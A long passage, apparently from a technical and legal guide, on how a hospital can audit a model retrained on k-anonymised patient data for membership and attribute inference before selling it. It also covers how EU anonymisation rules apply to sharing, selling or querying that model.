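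To measure how often this happens, Ganta and colleagues drew two samples from the Adult census dataset, with 5,000 people in both, and generalised each sample separately with Mondrian. At k = 5, intersecting the occupations in a person's two groups left only one for about 12 per cent of the shared people in Adult, and for about 60 per cent in IPUMS, a larger census dataset. Adult has only 14 occupations, compared with 247 in IPUMS, so two groups in Adult often share several. The attack assumes the attacker knows a person is in both tables and can find her group in each.

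Larger values of k reduced the number of people exposed, and additional tables increased it, mainly when k was small. Adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness helped but still left many people exposed and made the groups much larger. On IPUMS with k = 10, the average group had 45 people under plain k-anonymity, about 450 with ℓ = 5, and nearly 1,300 with t = 0.4.

A hospital that publishes a table every year can prevent such intersections by keeping the same group boundaries, but this exposes newcomers. If a group's diagnoses were asthma, asthma, diabetes, flu and depression last year, and this year's list is the same with hepatitis added, anyone who knows which patient joined can tell that she has hepatitis. The hospital could instead wait until at least k new patients are ready to join a group, so that comparing the two tables reveals a group of at least k newcomers.

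In 2007, Xiao and Tao proposed a more formal repair called m-invariance. Every group must contain at least m records, all with different diagnoses, and a patient who appears in several releases must always be in a group with the same set of diagnoses. An attacker who intersects the patient's groups across releases therefore cannot rule out any diagnosis in that set. When there are not enough suitable patients, the publisher adds invented records.

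M-invariance suits a published table better than a model's training data. If the confidential column is readmission, which has only two values, every group would have to pair one patient who returned with one who did not, and the model could learn nothing from the groups about who returns. M-invariance also does not protect Alice, because it requires the publisher to know about the other releases, and neither hospital controls what the other publishes.

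### Old models, checkpoints and yearly retraining

The simplest protection is never to let outsiders use the original model, because then they have nothing to compare with the retrained one. If they already use it, the hospital should withdraw it when the retrained model comes out, although customers will still have the answers they saved. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that copies can also remain on other people's machines because some users are slow to install an update.

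If both versions of the model must be available, the hospital can limit what they return. In tests by Chen and colleagues, returning only the predicted class reduced the attack's AUC from about 0.92 to 0.50 for a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset. Returning the class with its confidence value hardly helped, as the AUC was still about 0.90. They warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden confidence values through repeated queries. Training both versions with differential privacy also worked for logistic regression on the check-in data, where the AUC was about 0.52 at ε = 4.64.

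Stored checkpoints, the copies of a model that training software saves along the way, need the same care as old models. An early checkpoint has learned general patterns but has not yet memorised particular people, which makes it a useful baseline for an attack on the finished model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes an attack that scores a person's record on the finished model and similar records on an early checkpoint. The attack is best suited to a hospital auditing its own model, since outsiders can use it only if they obtain a checkpoint. The hospital should therefore leave checkpoints out of the files it sells and delete them once it no longer needs them.

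It should also store the original model and the raw table apart from the released model and let few people open them. Anyone who obtains the raw table has no need to compare models. (Keeping it also affects whether the law treats the retrained model as anonymous.)

Each yearly retraining releases more information about many of the same patients. Jagielski and colleagues found that seeing a model before and after an update raised the accuracy of membership inference on clothing photographs from 52 to 79 per cent. The risk was higher when the new data differed sharply from the old, as a hospital's might after it opens a new ward. For small updates, retraining on all the data leaked less than training on the new records alone, but for large updates it leaked more.

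With differential privacy, the hospital can keep a running total of the privacy loss, ε. Five yearly models with ε = 1 add up to ε = 5 for a patient whose record is in all of them, which could raise an attacker's certainty from 50 to 99.3 per cent. To keep the total at 1, the hospital could allow each model only 0.2. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez report that, in practice, repeated releases have pushed totals from 1 or below into two or even three digits.

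There is no such sum for k-anonymity, so a hospital that relies on generalisation should instead record every table and model it releases, who received it, which patients were in it and where the group boundaries were. Before the next release, it can intersect the new groups with the old ones and count how many patients would be left with fewer than k candidates. It can also retrain once for several erasure requests, as far as legal deadlines allow, because a single deletion is the easiest to detect.

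## Testing the model before it is released

Before selling the retrained model, the hospital can test it by attacking it. The hospital has an advantage over any outsider because it knows who is in the training table, has the code that made the model, and can rerun that code as often as it likes. A failed attack under these conditions is reassuring but does not prove the model safe, because someone may later devise a better attack.

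### Models with and without one patient

Carlini, Chien and colleagues describe membership inference as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). A referee trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a new one from the same population. The attacker can query the model and must then guess whether the record was in the training data.

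A model's high confidence about a patient is weak evidence that it was trained on her record. A readmission model will be confident about a healthy 25-year-old either way. The attacker needs to know how the model would have scored her with and without her record in the training data. The attacker can estimate this with shadow models, which are imitations of the target trained on data that the attacker controls. Shokri and colleagues used shadow models to learn how members' scores look in general, while Carlini and colleagues use them to learn how one patient's scores look. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps.

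1. Draw many training sets from the population, put the patient's record in half of them, and train a shadow model on each.
2. Note each shadow model's confidence p in her true outcome, and convert it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out values near 0 and 1, so that the results roughly follow a normal curve.
3. Fit one normal curve to the models trained with her record and another to the models trained without it.
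4. Query the real model about her, and compare the heights of the two curves at the score it gives:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Suppose the patient did return to hospital. Shadow models trained with her record typically give her a score of 0.80, and those trained without it 0.60, so the curves centre on 1.39 and 0.41. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the hospital's model scores her at 0.80, Λ is about 20, meaning that score is about 20 times as likely if the model was trained on her record as if it was not. If the curves are accurate, no other test of the same score can find more members at the same false positive rate.

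A version of the test that needs less computation uses only models trained without her record and estimates how often such a model would score her this high. Here the estimate is 0.7 per cent. Carlini and colleagues found this version only slightly weaker.

They usually trained 256 shadow models and could use the same 256 for every record, because each record was in half of the training sets. At six minutes per model, that takes about 26 hours. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) describes an attack that can work with a single reference model. The hospital should not need to use so few. If generalising its table and training a model together take 30 seconds, it can do both 1,000 times in a little over eight hours.

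The normal curves suit neural networks, but a decision tree can give a score of exactly 0 or 1, for which φ is infinite. For trees, the team should instead count how often each score occurs with and without the patient.

### Repeating the generalisation every time

Each shadow model needs its own run of every step that produced the hospital's model, including choosing the ranges and suppressing rare rows, starting from its own subset of the original rows. If an original model guided the choice of ranges, each run must also train its own original model first. Generalising the full table once and training the shadow models on subsets of the result would be quicker, but the ranges would then depend on every patient, including the one whose record a subset is supposed to lack.

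In the earlier six-person example, this shortcut would make the audit miss a difference that a real attacker could exploit. Leaving out the 34-year-old before generalising the data merged the two groups and changed the model's score for a 33-year-old from 1 to 0.4. Deleting the 34-year-old's row from the finished table leaves the groups as they were, so the score stays at 1.

The size of the shadow tables matters too. Carlini and colleagues train each shadow model on a random half of the data. With k unchanged, half the patients form about half as many groups, so the ranges are wider than in the real table. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) avoid this problem by keeping 49,500 of 50,000 training records in every run and varying only the other 500. The hospital could likewise keep 49,000 patients in every table and include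 each of the remaining 1,000 half the time. The result will be pessimistic, because this attacker knows nearly everyone else in the table.

Before querying a model, the team should convert the patient's exact values using that model's rule, as a buyer would. If the model accepts exact values, the team should also try nearby ages and the group's representative values, since the model may react more strongly to those.

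### Whom to test

A random sample of patients shows the typical risk but will probably miss the few who are much more exposed. Aerni and colleagues measured the difference with 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack found about 4 per cent of the training pictures overall, but it succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time on the most exposed picture.

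Few teams can train 20,000 models, so the researchers suggest planting canaries, which are artificial records meant to be as exposed as the worst real one. They used 500 pictures with random wrong labels. With only 64 models, the attack did about as well on these as on the most exposed real picture. The success rate was lower, at 63 per cent, on the 500 most exposed real pictures, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

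For the hospital, a canary could be a copy of a real record with the opposite outcome. That may not be enough, because a model trained only on coarse columns averages the wrong outcome with those of the rest of the group. The team should give some canaries rare combinations of values in the columns left exact. It should give others extreme ages, to test whether one person can shift the ranges. The canaries should differ from one another, or the model will learn them as a pattern. The team should add them only to the test models and not to the model for sale.

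The team should include in its tests a random sample of real patients, everyone who was in a very small group before generalisation, and patients with unexpected outcomes or rare values in the exact columns. It should choose these patients before it sees any results. It also has to add or remove all of a patient's rows together. In early runs, Knolle and colleagues varied single records instead, and underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

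### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack's average accuracy does not show whether it can identify anyone with certainty. Suppose the team tests 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, and an attack identifies 50 of the members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 9,950 people. It is right about 50 + 9,950/2 = 5,025 times, an accuracy of 50.25 per cent. Another attack might have a 50.25 per cent chance of being right about each person. Its accuracy is the same, but it is useless, while the first attack has exposed 50 people. Goldsteen and colleagues' figure of 51 per cent, for their forest trained on generalised loans, is also an average. An attack that identified 4 per cent of the members with certainty and guessed the rest could produce it, and so could an attack that identified nobody.

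Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This is the share of members an attack finds when it may wrongly accuse only, say, one non-member in 1,000. They rescored older attacks on CIFAR-10 in this way:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse the records with the smallest errors | 59.4% | 0.0% |
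| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest average accuracy, but it finds more members than the two attacks above it. It concentrates on outliers and makes no confident guesses about anyone else. The simplest attack fails on the records it rates most likely to be members. Of the 1 per cent of records with the smallest errors, only 48 per cent were members.

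The new measure still combines everyone's results, so it can hide a serious risk to one person. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd "defence" that reveals only whether one particular person is in the table. In a test on 10,000 people, the true positive rate could exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, even though that person has no privacy. The team should therefore also calculate a result for each patient it tests.

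### How far to trust an accusation

An attacker who gets a positive result also has to consider how likely the person was to be a member in the first place. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after the attack = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

An attack with a true positive rate of 2 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent multiplies the odds by 20.

| Chance of membership before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after a positive result |
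|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, criticise nearly all papers on membership inference for assuming that half the people tested are members, or for omitting the figures needed to correct for this. They give the example of an attack that finds every member but also accuses 5 per cent of non-members. Its accusations multiply the odds that someone is a member by 20, so they are as likely to be right as those in the table, but it finds 50 times as many members. An audit therefore has to report both precision (the share of accusations that are right) and recall (the share of members found).

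The starting chance that someone is a patient depends on what the attacker already knows. If the hospital's 50,000 patients live in a city of five million, a stranger starts at 1 per cent for any given resident. A neighbour who saw the ambulance may start well above 50 per cent and needs little information from the model.

Small counts make these figures uncertain. With 5,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent means that five are wrongly identified as members. Because of chance, an attack that makes five such errors could have an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.23 per cent, so the 17 per cent in the table could be anything from 8 to 38 per cent. Pooling results from many models reduces this uncertainty. In Aerni and colleagues' design, 64 models and 500 canaries give 16,000 tests of records that were absent from the training data, so a rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds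 to 16 errors.

The team must also choose the score at which the attack classes someone as a member. It could find the best cut-off from its own list of members, but an outsider would not have that list. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) set the cut-off from shadow models alone. The actual false positive rate then missed its target, and precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels, especially when at most 10 per cent of the people tested were members.

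### An audit of seven medical datasets

The most detailed audit of medical models is by Knolle and colleagues, published in *Nature* in June 2026. They used seven datasets: two collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs, retinal scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms, and a table of 418,007 emergency-department visits by 201,213 patients. For each dataset, they trained 200 neural networks, each on a random half of the patients, and took standard precautions against overfitting. The networks for the emergency table used 64 clinical features to predict whether a patient would be admitted.

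The attack was a likelihood-ratio test like LiRA. Knolle and colleagues scored each record by the probability that a model trained on it gives it a higher confidence than a model that was not:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the other symbols are those used for LiRA. For the patient with typical scores of 0.80 and 0.60, the AUC is 0.96. A person with several records received the highest of those records' scores, since an attacker who recognises one record has established that the person was in the training data.

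In every dataset, a few patients were very exposed. Average scores, which were close to guessing, did not show this, and neither did measuring the attacks at a very low false positive rate. These patients' high scores are unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 models on each side, chance alone would raise the highest of 418,007 scores to roughly 0.7, not 0.95.

Patients from small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed 1 per cent of records. The mammogram models predicted only breast density and were given no diagnoses, but images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. Images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. Most of the groups with the largest excess made up less than a fifth of their dataset, but group size explains only part of the pattern because its correlation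 with exposure was weak to moderate.

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models, using one downloaded model for comparison and no graphics processor. The attacks' AUCs across all records were 0.61 and 0.65. Differences between hospitals may explain part of that success, because the members and non-members were patients at different hospitals.

Daniel Rückert, a senior member of the team, called the danger to the most exposed patients "not a tolerable risk" in a report by his research centre, MCML (2026). The study does not show how much generalisation would reduce that danger, because all its models were trained on exact records. Goldsteen and colleagues tested models trained on generalised records but reported only averages. The hospital therefore has to measure the risk to the most exposed patients in a k-anonymous table itself.

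### Testing generalisation as a defence

The hospital is using generalisation as a defence against attacks, and published tests of such defences have often been too easy to pass. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five methods meant to protect privacy without a formal guarantee. One trains the final model only on synthetic pictures. The case for generalisation is similar, since the model is never trained on anyone's exact record. When attacks were adapted to each method and aimed at canaries, the leaks were about ten times as large as earlier evaluations had suggested, and none of the five methods gave effective protection.

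They also compared the five with differentially private training that used very little noise. Its ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee, but it resisted the attacks better than all five at similar accuracy. The experiments used only CIFAR-10, and none of the methods was generalisation, so the ranking may not hold for hospital tables. But the hospital can easily repeat the comparison by training a model on the raw table with just enough noise to match the retrained model's accuracy, then attacking both. If the noisy model leaks less, the hospital has little reason to release the retrained one.

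The team should also check that its attack works by running the same code on a deliberately overfitted model, where many members ought to be easy to find. If the attack fails there too, a good result for the retrained model is not evidence that it protects privacy.

Attribute inference needs a different comparison. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) gives the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers, which would be right 98 per cent of the time if it always answered "male". Nobody in the table would lose any privacy as a result. The fair baseline is the best prediction anyone could make about a person from data that leaves her out. Francis and Wagner apply this baseline to a model for dosing the drug warfarin. An attack on the model predicted patients' genetic markers 22 per cent more accurately than guesses based on general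 frequencies, but only 3 per cent more accurately for training patients than for other patients.

The measured risk can rise even with a fairer baseline. Francis also scores the attack on only its most confident predictions, since the attack may be accurate for just a few people. In tests on moderately anonymised tables, this showed a risk in over 25 per cent of attacks that the older measure had labelled safe.

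### The case that the threat is weak

The main sceptics work at Rovira i Virgili University in Catalonia. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) gives their central argument, that an attacker cannot be certain that someone is in the table unless it covers the whole population, in which case everyone is in it. He adds that even with such a table, an attacker could learn a neighbour's income only if everyone in the table who fits the neighbour's description earns about the same.

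He argues that a hospital can easily defeat both inferences. It can train on a random sample of its patients, which leaves doubt about whether any given patient's record was used, and it can apply ℓ-diversity or t-closeness if the confidential values in a group are too similar. By contrast, he warns that a meaningful level of differential privacy can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Jebreel and colleagues add that in medicine even a 1 per cent loss can have serious consequences, especially for patients with rare diseases.

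Their March 2026 review also examines whether the attacks work. It covers 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and sets four practical conditions.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The model is at most 10 points more accurate on its training data than on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model's accuracy is within 5 per cent of the best available | 12 of 50 |
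| At least 95 per cent of accusations are right when 10 per cent of people are members | 16 of 61 |
| The attack does not need several extra models, very many queries or other heavy computation | 5 of the 13 attacks |

No combination met all four conditions. LiRA was reliable on most of its datasets, but it failed the last condition on all of them, and the models it attacked on the image datasets were much less accurate than the best models. Jebreel and Sánchez, whose results the review cites, tested LiRA on models with stronger measures against overfitting and found it much less effective, while the models kept their accuracy. The records it flagged also changed considerably from one training run to the next.

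These are good reasons to distrust alarming results from badly trained models. They also support an easy early check. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success closely followed the ratio of a model's average error on new records to its average error on training records. The hospital can calculate this ratio without running an attack, but because it uses averages, it cannot identify the few patients who are most exposed.

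The computing condition is harder to defend for a hospital table because it treats training two extra models as demanding, whereas an attacker could train hundreds of small models overnight. An accusation that a patient's record was used in training can also be reliable even when results vary between models. In the LiRA example, a model trained without the patient would score her above 0.84 once in 1,000 times, while a model trained with her would do so 26 per cent of the time. Two models trained separately with her record would both score her above 0.84 only 7 per cent of the time. Yet if an attacker starts with a 10 per cent chance that she is a member, a single score above 0.84 raises it to 97 per cent.

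That is above the review's threshold of 95 per cent. If the two curves are equally wide, anyone with an individual AUC above about 0.94 would exceed it at this false positive rate. If Knolle and colleagues' individual scores are accurate, a patient at 0.95 would reach about 96 per cent, and one at 0.99 about 98 per cent. The review appeared three months before the *Nature* study and assessed reliability across whole datasets, so it did not cover patients like these.

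The two sides rely on different evidence. The sceptics' counts come from neural networks that classify public benchmark data, mostly pictures, with a few tables such as Adult and the Texas hospital records. Their argument about certainty applies to any model, but it matters less if the attacker knows a lot about the person or will settle for a good guess. The *Nature* study covers real clinical data and individual patients, but it measures only whether an attacker can detect membership, not whether detection would harm anyone. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that clinical training sets are often small, which makes membership easier to detect, whereas the sceptics expect important models to learn from large and varied datasets.

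Both sides think the risk is greatest when everyone in a table has the same disease. Knolle told Physics World that the risk grows as the training group becomes more specific (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*).

### What to report and what should stop a release

The report should give a reviewer enough to repeat the audit: the code, the random seeds, the list of patients in each shadow table, and the raw scores. The reviewer can then rerun a few shadow models from the raw table and check that the generalisation really starts afresh each time. The results should include:

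- the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent, with the number of errors behind each figure
- precision for starting chances of 1, 10 and 50 per cent
- the distribution of individual scores, with separate results for canaries, rare patients and the random sample
- the results for the original model, the overfitted model and the differentially private one
- the same tests with only the facts that a neighbour or employer might know.

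The last item affects how serious a positive result is. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* proposes that a model should fail the test if a query that reveals membership also contains enough to identify the patient, such as a unique diagnosis.

The individual results contain confidential information about real patients, so they should go to the reviewer but not to the buyer. The team should also confirm the highest scores with a new batch of shadow models, because some people in any long list will score high by chance.

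Before it sees the test results, the hospital should decide which results would stop the release. If membership of the table is confidential, as in an HIV programme, it should stop the release if the attack can identify even one real patient with 95 per cent precision, starting from a realistic chance that she is in the table. The sceptics proposed that level as proof of a reliable attack, so it is a lenient limit. An insurer might act on much weaker evidence, so the hospital could reasonably stop the release at 50 per cent.

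For an ordinary readmission model, an attacker who detects membership learns only that someone was once a patient. The hospital could accept some exposure to an attacker who already holds the full record. It should not release the model if the attack works using only what a neighbour might know, or if the attack predicts anyone's diagnosis or outcome with 95 per cent precision when the fair baseline cannot. If only canaries are exposed, the team should look for real patients who resemble them and test those patients' records too before it approves the sale.

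Deleting an exposed patient's row is not enough, because removing it can change the groups and expose someone else. After any such change, the hospital has to retrain the model and repeat the audit.

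## Whether the model counts as anonymous when it is shared, sold or stored

Goldsteen and colleagues conclude that once the hospital has retrained its model on a k-anonymous table, the model is no longer personal information. They rely on Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exempts anonymous information from the regulation's rules. If they are right, the software company needs no legal basis to hold the model, and patients have no right to have their data erased from it.

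Under Recital 26, information is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". The recital does not mention k-anonymity. The conclusion that the model is anonymous therefore depends on the table being anonymous and on the model inheriting that status from it.

The second step is mostly sound. A model trained only on a table cannot contain more information about a patient than the table does, so if the table were anonymous to everyone, the model would be too. The retrained model also reuses settings that the hospital tuned on the raw records, but these are usually a few numbers. The first step is weaker because a minimum group size does not stop an outsider from using a column left exact, or a diagnosis that everyone in a group shares. Goldsteen and colleagues themselves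 cite a 2020 study for the European Parliament, which found that linking information to a person does not require certainty and that a degree of probability may be enough.

### The same data can be anonymous for one holder only

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026), the case began when the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders of Banco Popular Español. The Board replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which the Board's privacy statement had not mentioned. The court held that coded comments might not be personal data for a recipient that had no reasonable way to find out who wrote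 them.

The agency still should have told the shareholders that Deloitte would receive their comments. The court assessed the duty to inform people from the agency's position when it collected the comments, and at that point the agency knew who the shareholders were. By the same reasoning, the hospital may have to tell patients who will receive its generalised table, even if the recipient could never identify them.

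The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, used this ruling in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines update advice from 2014. The board adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, so the text may still change. Lawyers at Freshfields predict in *Anonymous or not?* (2026) that its essence will stay the same.

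Under the draft, the hospital has to consider who might get the data and what each of them could do with it. It can ignore a method of identification that is impossible, is effectively prohibited by law, or would take wholly disproportionate time, cost and labour. It should not rely on a recipient's apparent lack of motive, and it cannot rely on a lack of skill if the recipient could easily hire an expert. The EDPB adds that most known techniques run in a reasonable time on ordinary computers, and expects AI agents to make them cheaper.

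A contract that forbids re-identification provides only limited support for treating a model as anonymous. The EDPB does not treat it as a prohibition by law, because the parties can revise or ignore it. A reliable, verifiable and enforceable contract can support technical protection but cannot replace it.

The likelihood of identification must also be insignificant for each person in the table, though the protection need not be equally strong for all. If five patients in a table of 50,000 remain identifiable, the hospital must treat the whole table as personal data unless it handles those five records separately. It cannot easily do the same with a finished model, because it would have to remove those patients' influence from the model. The few highly exposed patients that Knolle and colleagues found would therefore matter legally, even if the average result were good.

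The draft also weakens the case for one use that Goldsteen and colleagues had in mind, sending the generalised table to a cloud provider for training. When a provider works on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB judges the data from the hospital's perspective. The hospital can identify its patients, so the table is personal data for the provider too, whatever the value of k. If an independent research institute received the same table and chose its own purposes, the EDPB would judge the data from the institute's perspective.

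### Three criteria, applied to the table and the model

The hospital can assess anonymity in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it considers what each likely recipient knows and can do, as the law requires. Under the simplified approach, it ignores those differences and checks whether anyone could identify a patient. The simplified approach may lead the hospital to treat anonymous data as personal, but it makes the hospital less likely to miss a recipient with unusual knowledge. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and moving to the contextual one if the hospital finds a possible attack.

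Both approaches use the same three criteria. Data that meet all three "can be safely considered anonymous", according to the draft's summary, although a later passage uses the weaker phrase "may be regarded as anonymous". Data that fail a criterion need further analysis but may still be anonymous.

**No Record Isolation** means that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to one person. This condition covers all columns together, so many k-anonymous tables fail it. The four patients in the earlier group had the same postcode and age range, but their exact months of admission made every row unique.

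A dataset can be anonymous even if its records are unique. PPC Land describes the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions, where nearly every set of answers is unique but nothing connects any of them to a person. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, emphasises whether a unique record lets someone distinguish a person and treat them differently. A neighbour who remembers the month the ambulance came could do that with the hospital's table.

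**No Linkage** means that nobody can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. Generalisation helps most here. If the list of quasi-identifiers is complete, the 1/k bound limits how often a match can be correct. But according to the same commentary, the draft does not explain when to use k-anonymity, generalisation or suppression, so the hospital cannot look up a sufficient value of k.

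The draft does give an example involving a generalised table. A research institute holds patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis, and has deleted the original data. Anyone who knew a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and knew that she was in the table, could link her to data in it. The institute accepts that the table might leak, but considers it extremely unlikely to reach anyone who knows who took part. Its researchers never treated the patients and have no list of them. On that reasoning, nobody likely to obtain the table could make the link.

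The hospital is in a different position, because its staff know who the patients were. If it sold the table to a local insurer, the insurer might know this too. A successful membership inference attack would also reveal whether a particular person was one of the patients, which the institute's reasoning assumes nobody knows.

**No Inference** means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it depends on the data rather than on general knowledge and using it could affect that person's rights or interests. For example, a bank might use old loan records to predict that a new applicant will default. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the old records still are not, because she was never in them.

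Likewise, the readmission model does not violate the criterion by predicting that a new patient will return to hospital. The buyer still has to follow the GDPR when it enters her details and stores the prediction, because using an anonymous model does not make the patient's data anonymous.

For people who were in the training data, the EDPB proposes comparing what an attacker can infer from A(D) and A(D′), where D is the original data, D′ is the same data without one patient's records, and A is the process that turns the data into what the hospital releases. For a model, A would include both the generalisation and the training. If the attacker can draw a conclusion about the patient from A(D) but not from A(D′), the conclusion depends on that patient's records. If the attacker can draw it equally well from both, it comes from knowledge about people in general.

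Auditors make the same comparison when they use shadow models. In the earlier example of six people, a conclusion about the 34-year-old could depend on her record, whereas an ordinary prediction about one patient in a group of 100 would hardly depend on that patient's record.

Generalising data does not guarantee anonymity. In another of the EDPB's examples, the institute replaces its table with counts of diagnoses for each combination of sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these details about a patient, and knows that the counts include her, can still infer her diagnosis. The risk is greatest when most of the matching people have the same diagnosis, as in the group of four cancer patients.

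### What the regulators say about models and membership

The board had already addressed models in Opinion 28/2024, which answered questions from the Irish authority. *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use* (Armangau, 2024) reported that the opinion left national authorities some leeway. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not.

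The 2026 draft places AI models under the No Inference criterion. It treats a model as a summary of correlations in the original data, and says an attacker can query the model to learn something new about a particular person. If that information is specific and meaningful, the model fails the criterion.

The draft also covers membership inference, with an example in which someone works out from a supposedly anonymous rowing club dataset that Alex was in the original data and is therefore a member. The EDPB says that such an inference may itself reveal something about a person or be the first step towards other inferences. It does not say that every successful attack makes a model personal data. But learning that someone was in a hospital's patient data reveals a fact about their health care, and in some tables it also reveals a diagnosis.

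An attacker's technique counts as effective if its results are accurate and reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, even if they are not certain. It can count even if it works against only one person. In the EDPB's counterexample, an attacker infers one employee's salary correctly but cannot tell which of many guesses is right, so the technique is not effective. By this standard too, a few reliable inferences matter more than an attack's average accuracy.

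### Why the model needs its own assessment

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) argue in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that anonymity assessments should examine the generative model, whereas people usually assess a table it produced. Generative models learn from real records and produce artificial ones. Older products used a model to make one artificial table and then discarded the model, so assessing the table made sense. Newer products let customers query the model and generate as many tables as they like, so one harmless-looking table is poor evidence of what the model could reveal.

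They match three risks that European regulators have long used to attacks that a tester can run:

| Legal risk | Attack on the model |
|---|---|
| Singling out a person | Comparing outputs with and without their record |
| Linking records | Membership inference |
| Inferring an attribute | Attribute inference |
| All three | Reconstructing whole records |

A successful attack is evidence that the hospital has not dealt with the corresponding risk, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it has, because the list of attacks is incomplete. Ganev and De Cristofaro do not set a success rate above which a model stops being anonymous. They put membership inference under linkage, whereas the EDPB discusses it under inference, but failing either criterion leads to further analysis.

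They borrow their imagined attacker, the "motivated intruder", from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. This intruder is competent, has appropriate resources and wants to identify someone. They conclude that being artificial does not by itself make data anonymous. Differential privacy could provide enough protection in a suitable context, but tests of how closely artificial records resemble real ones could not.

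Their argument needs some adjustment for a model trained on generalised records. Such a model cannot contain more about the patients than its training table does, so if the table were anonymous to everyone, the model would not need a separate assessment. But the institute's table was anonymous only because of who was likely to see it. A model trained on that table might go to different people, so it would not necessarily be anonymous just because the table was.

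The hospital could also have good grounds to release a model but not the table it was trained on. A table may contain many unique rows, while a small logistic regression trained on it reveals almost nothing about any of them. A nearest-neighbour model includes its training rows, so assessing it is nearly the same as assessing the table.

### Selling the weights to a stranger

A buyer who receives the weights can study them without limit, copy them and pass them on. The hospital therefore has to consider whether later recipients could identify someone, as well as whether the software company could. According to the EDPB, the data are personal for a transfer and for the third party receiving them if the company is reasonably likely to make that transfer and nobody can rule out that the third party has reasonable means of identifying someone. The data also become indirectly personal for the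 company.

If the buyer may resell the model freely, the likely recipients include insurers, employers and journalists. The simplified approach is sensible here because the hospital cannot list what each of them knows. Its audit should assume an attacker who has the weights and a lot of outside information.

The EDPB warns that identification usually gets easier over time, as techniques improve and more outside data appear. If the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data become personal data again, and whoever is processing them must comply with the GDPR. The hospital can reassess the model every year, but it cannot recall copies that it no longer controls.

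A retrained model could still count as anonymous. The case would be strongest for a simple model trained on a few coarse columns, where many people share each combination of values, the predicted outcome is not confidential, and an audit found nobody exposed. A differential privacy guarantee with a small ε would strengthen it further. Achieving k-anonymity with k = 5 on the chosen columns would not be enough by itself.

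### Letting a partner send queries

The EDPB takes effective and permanent restrictions on access into account, so the limits the hospital can set on a query service count in its favour. The hospital can also use the contextual approach more confidently because it knows who the partner is.

However, a partner may know more about the patients than a stranger. Suppose the partner is a clinic that refers half of its patients to the hospital. Before any attack, it can estimate a 50 per cent chance that any given patient of the clinic is in the training data, so a positive result from a membership attack would leave it far more certain than a stranger with the same result. The partner may also have saved the original model's answers from last year.

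Query access reduces what the recipient can do, but the hospital has to test the model against what that recipient knows. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reads the guidelines' passage on querying models as a warning to organisations that assume model outputs are anonymous. The contract can ban attacks and resale, and the hospital can cut off a partner that breaks it. These measures are more useful with query access than in a sale, because the hospital can check and enforce them.

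If the hospital later gives the partner the file, or opens the service to the public, its assessment no longer applies.

### Keeping the model beside the raw data

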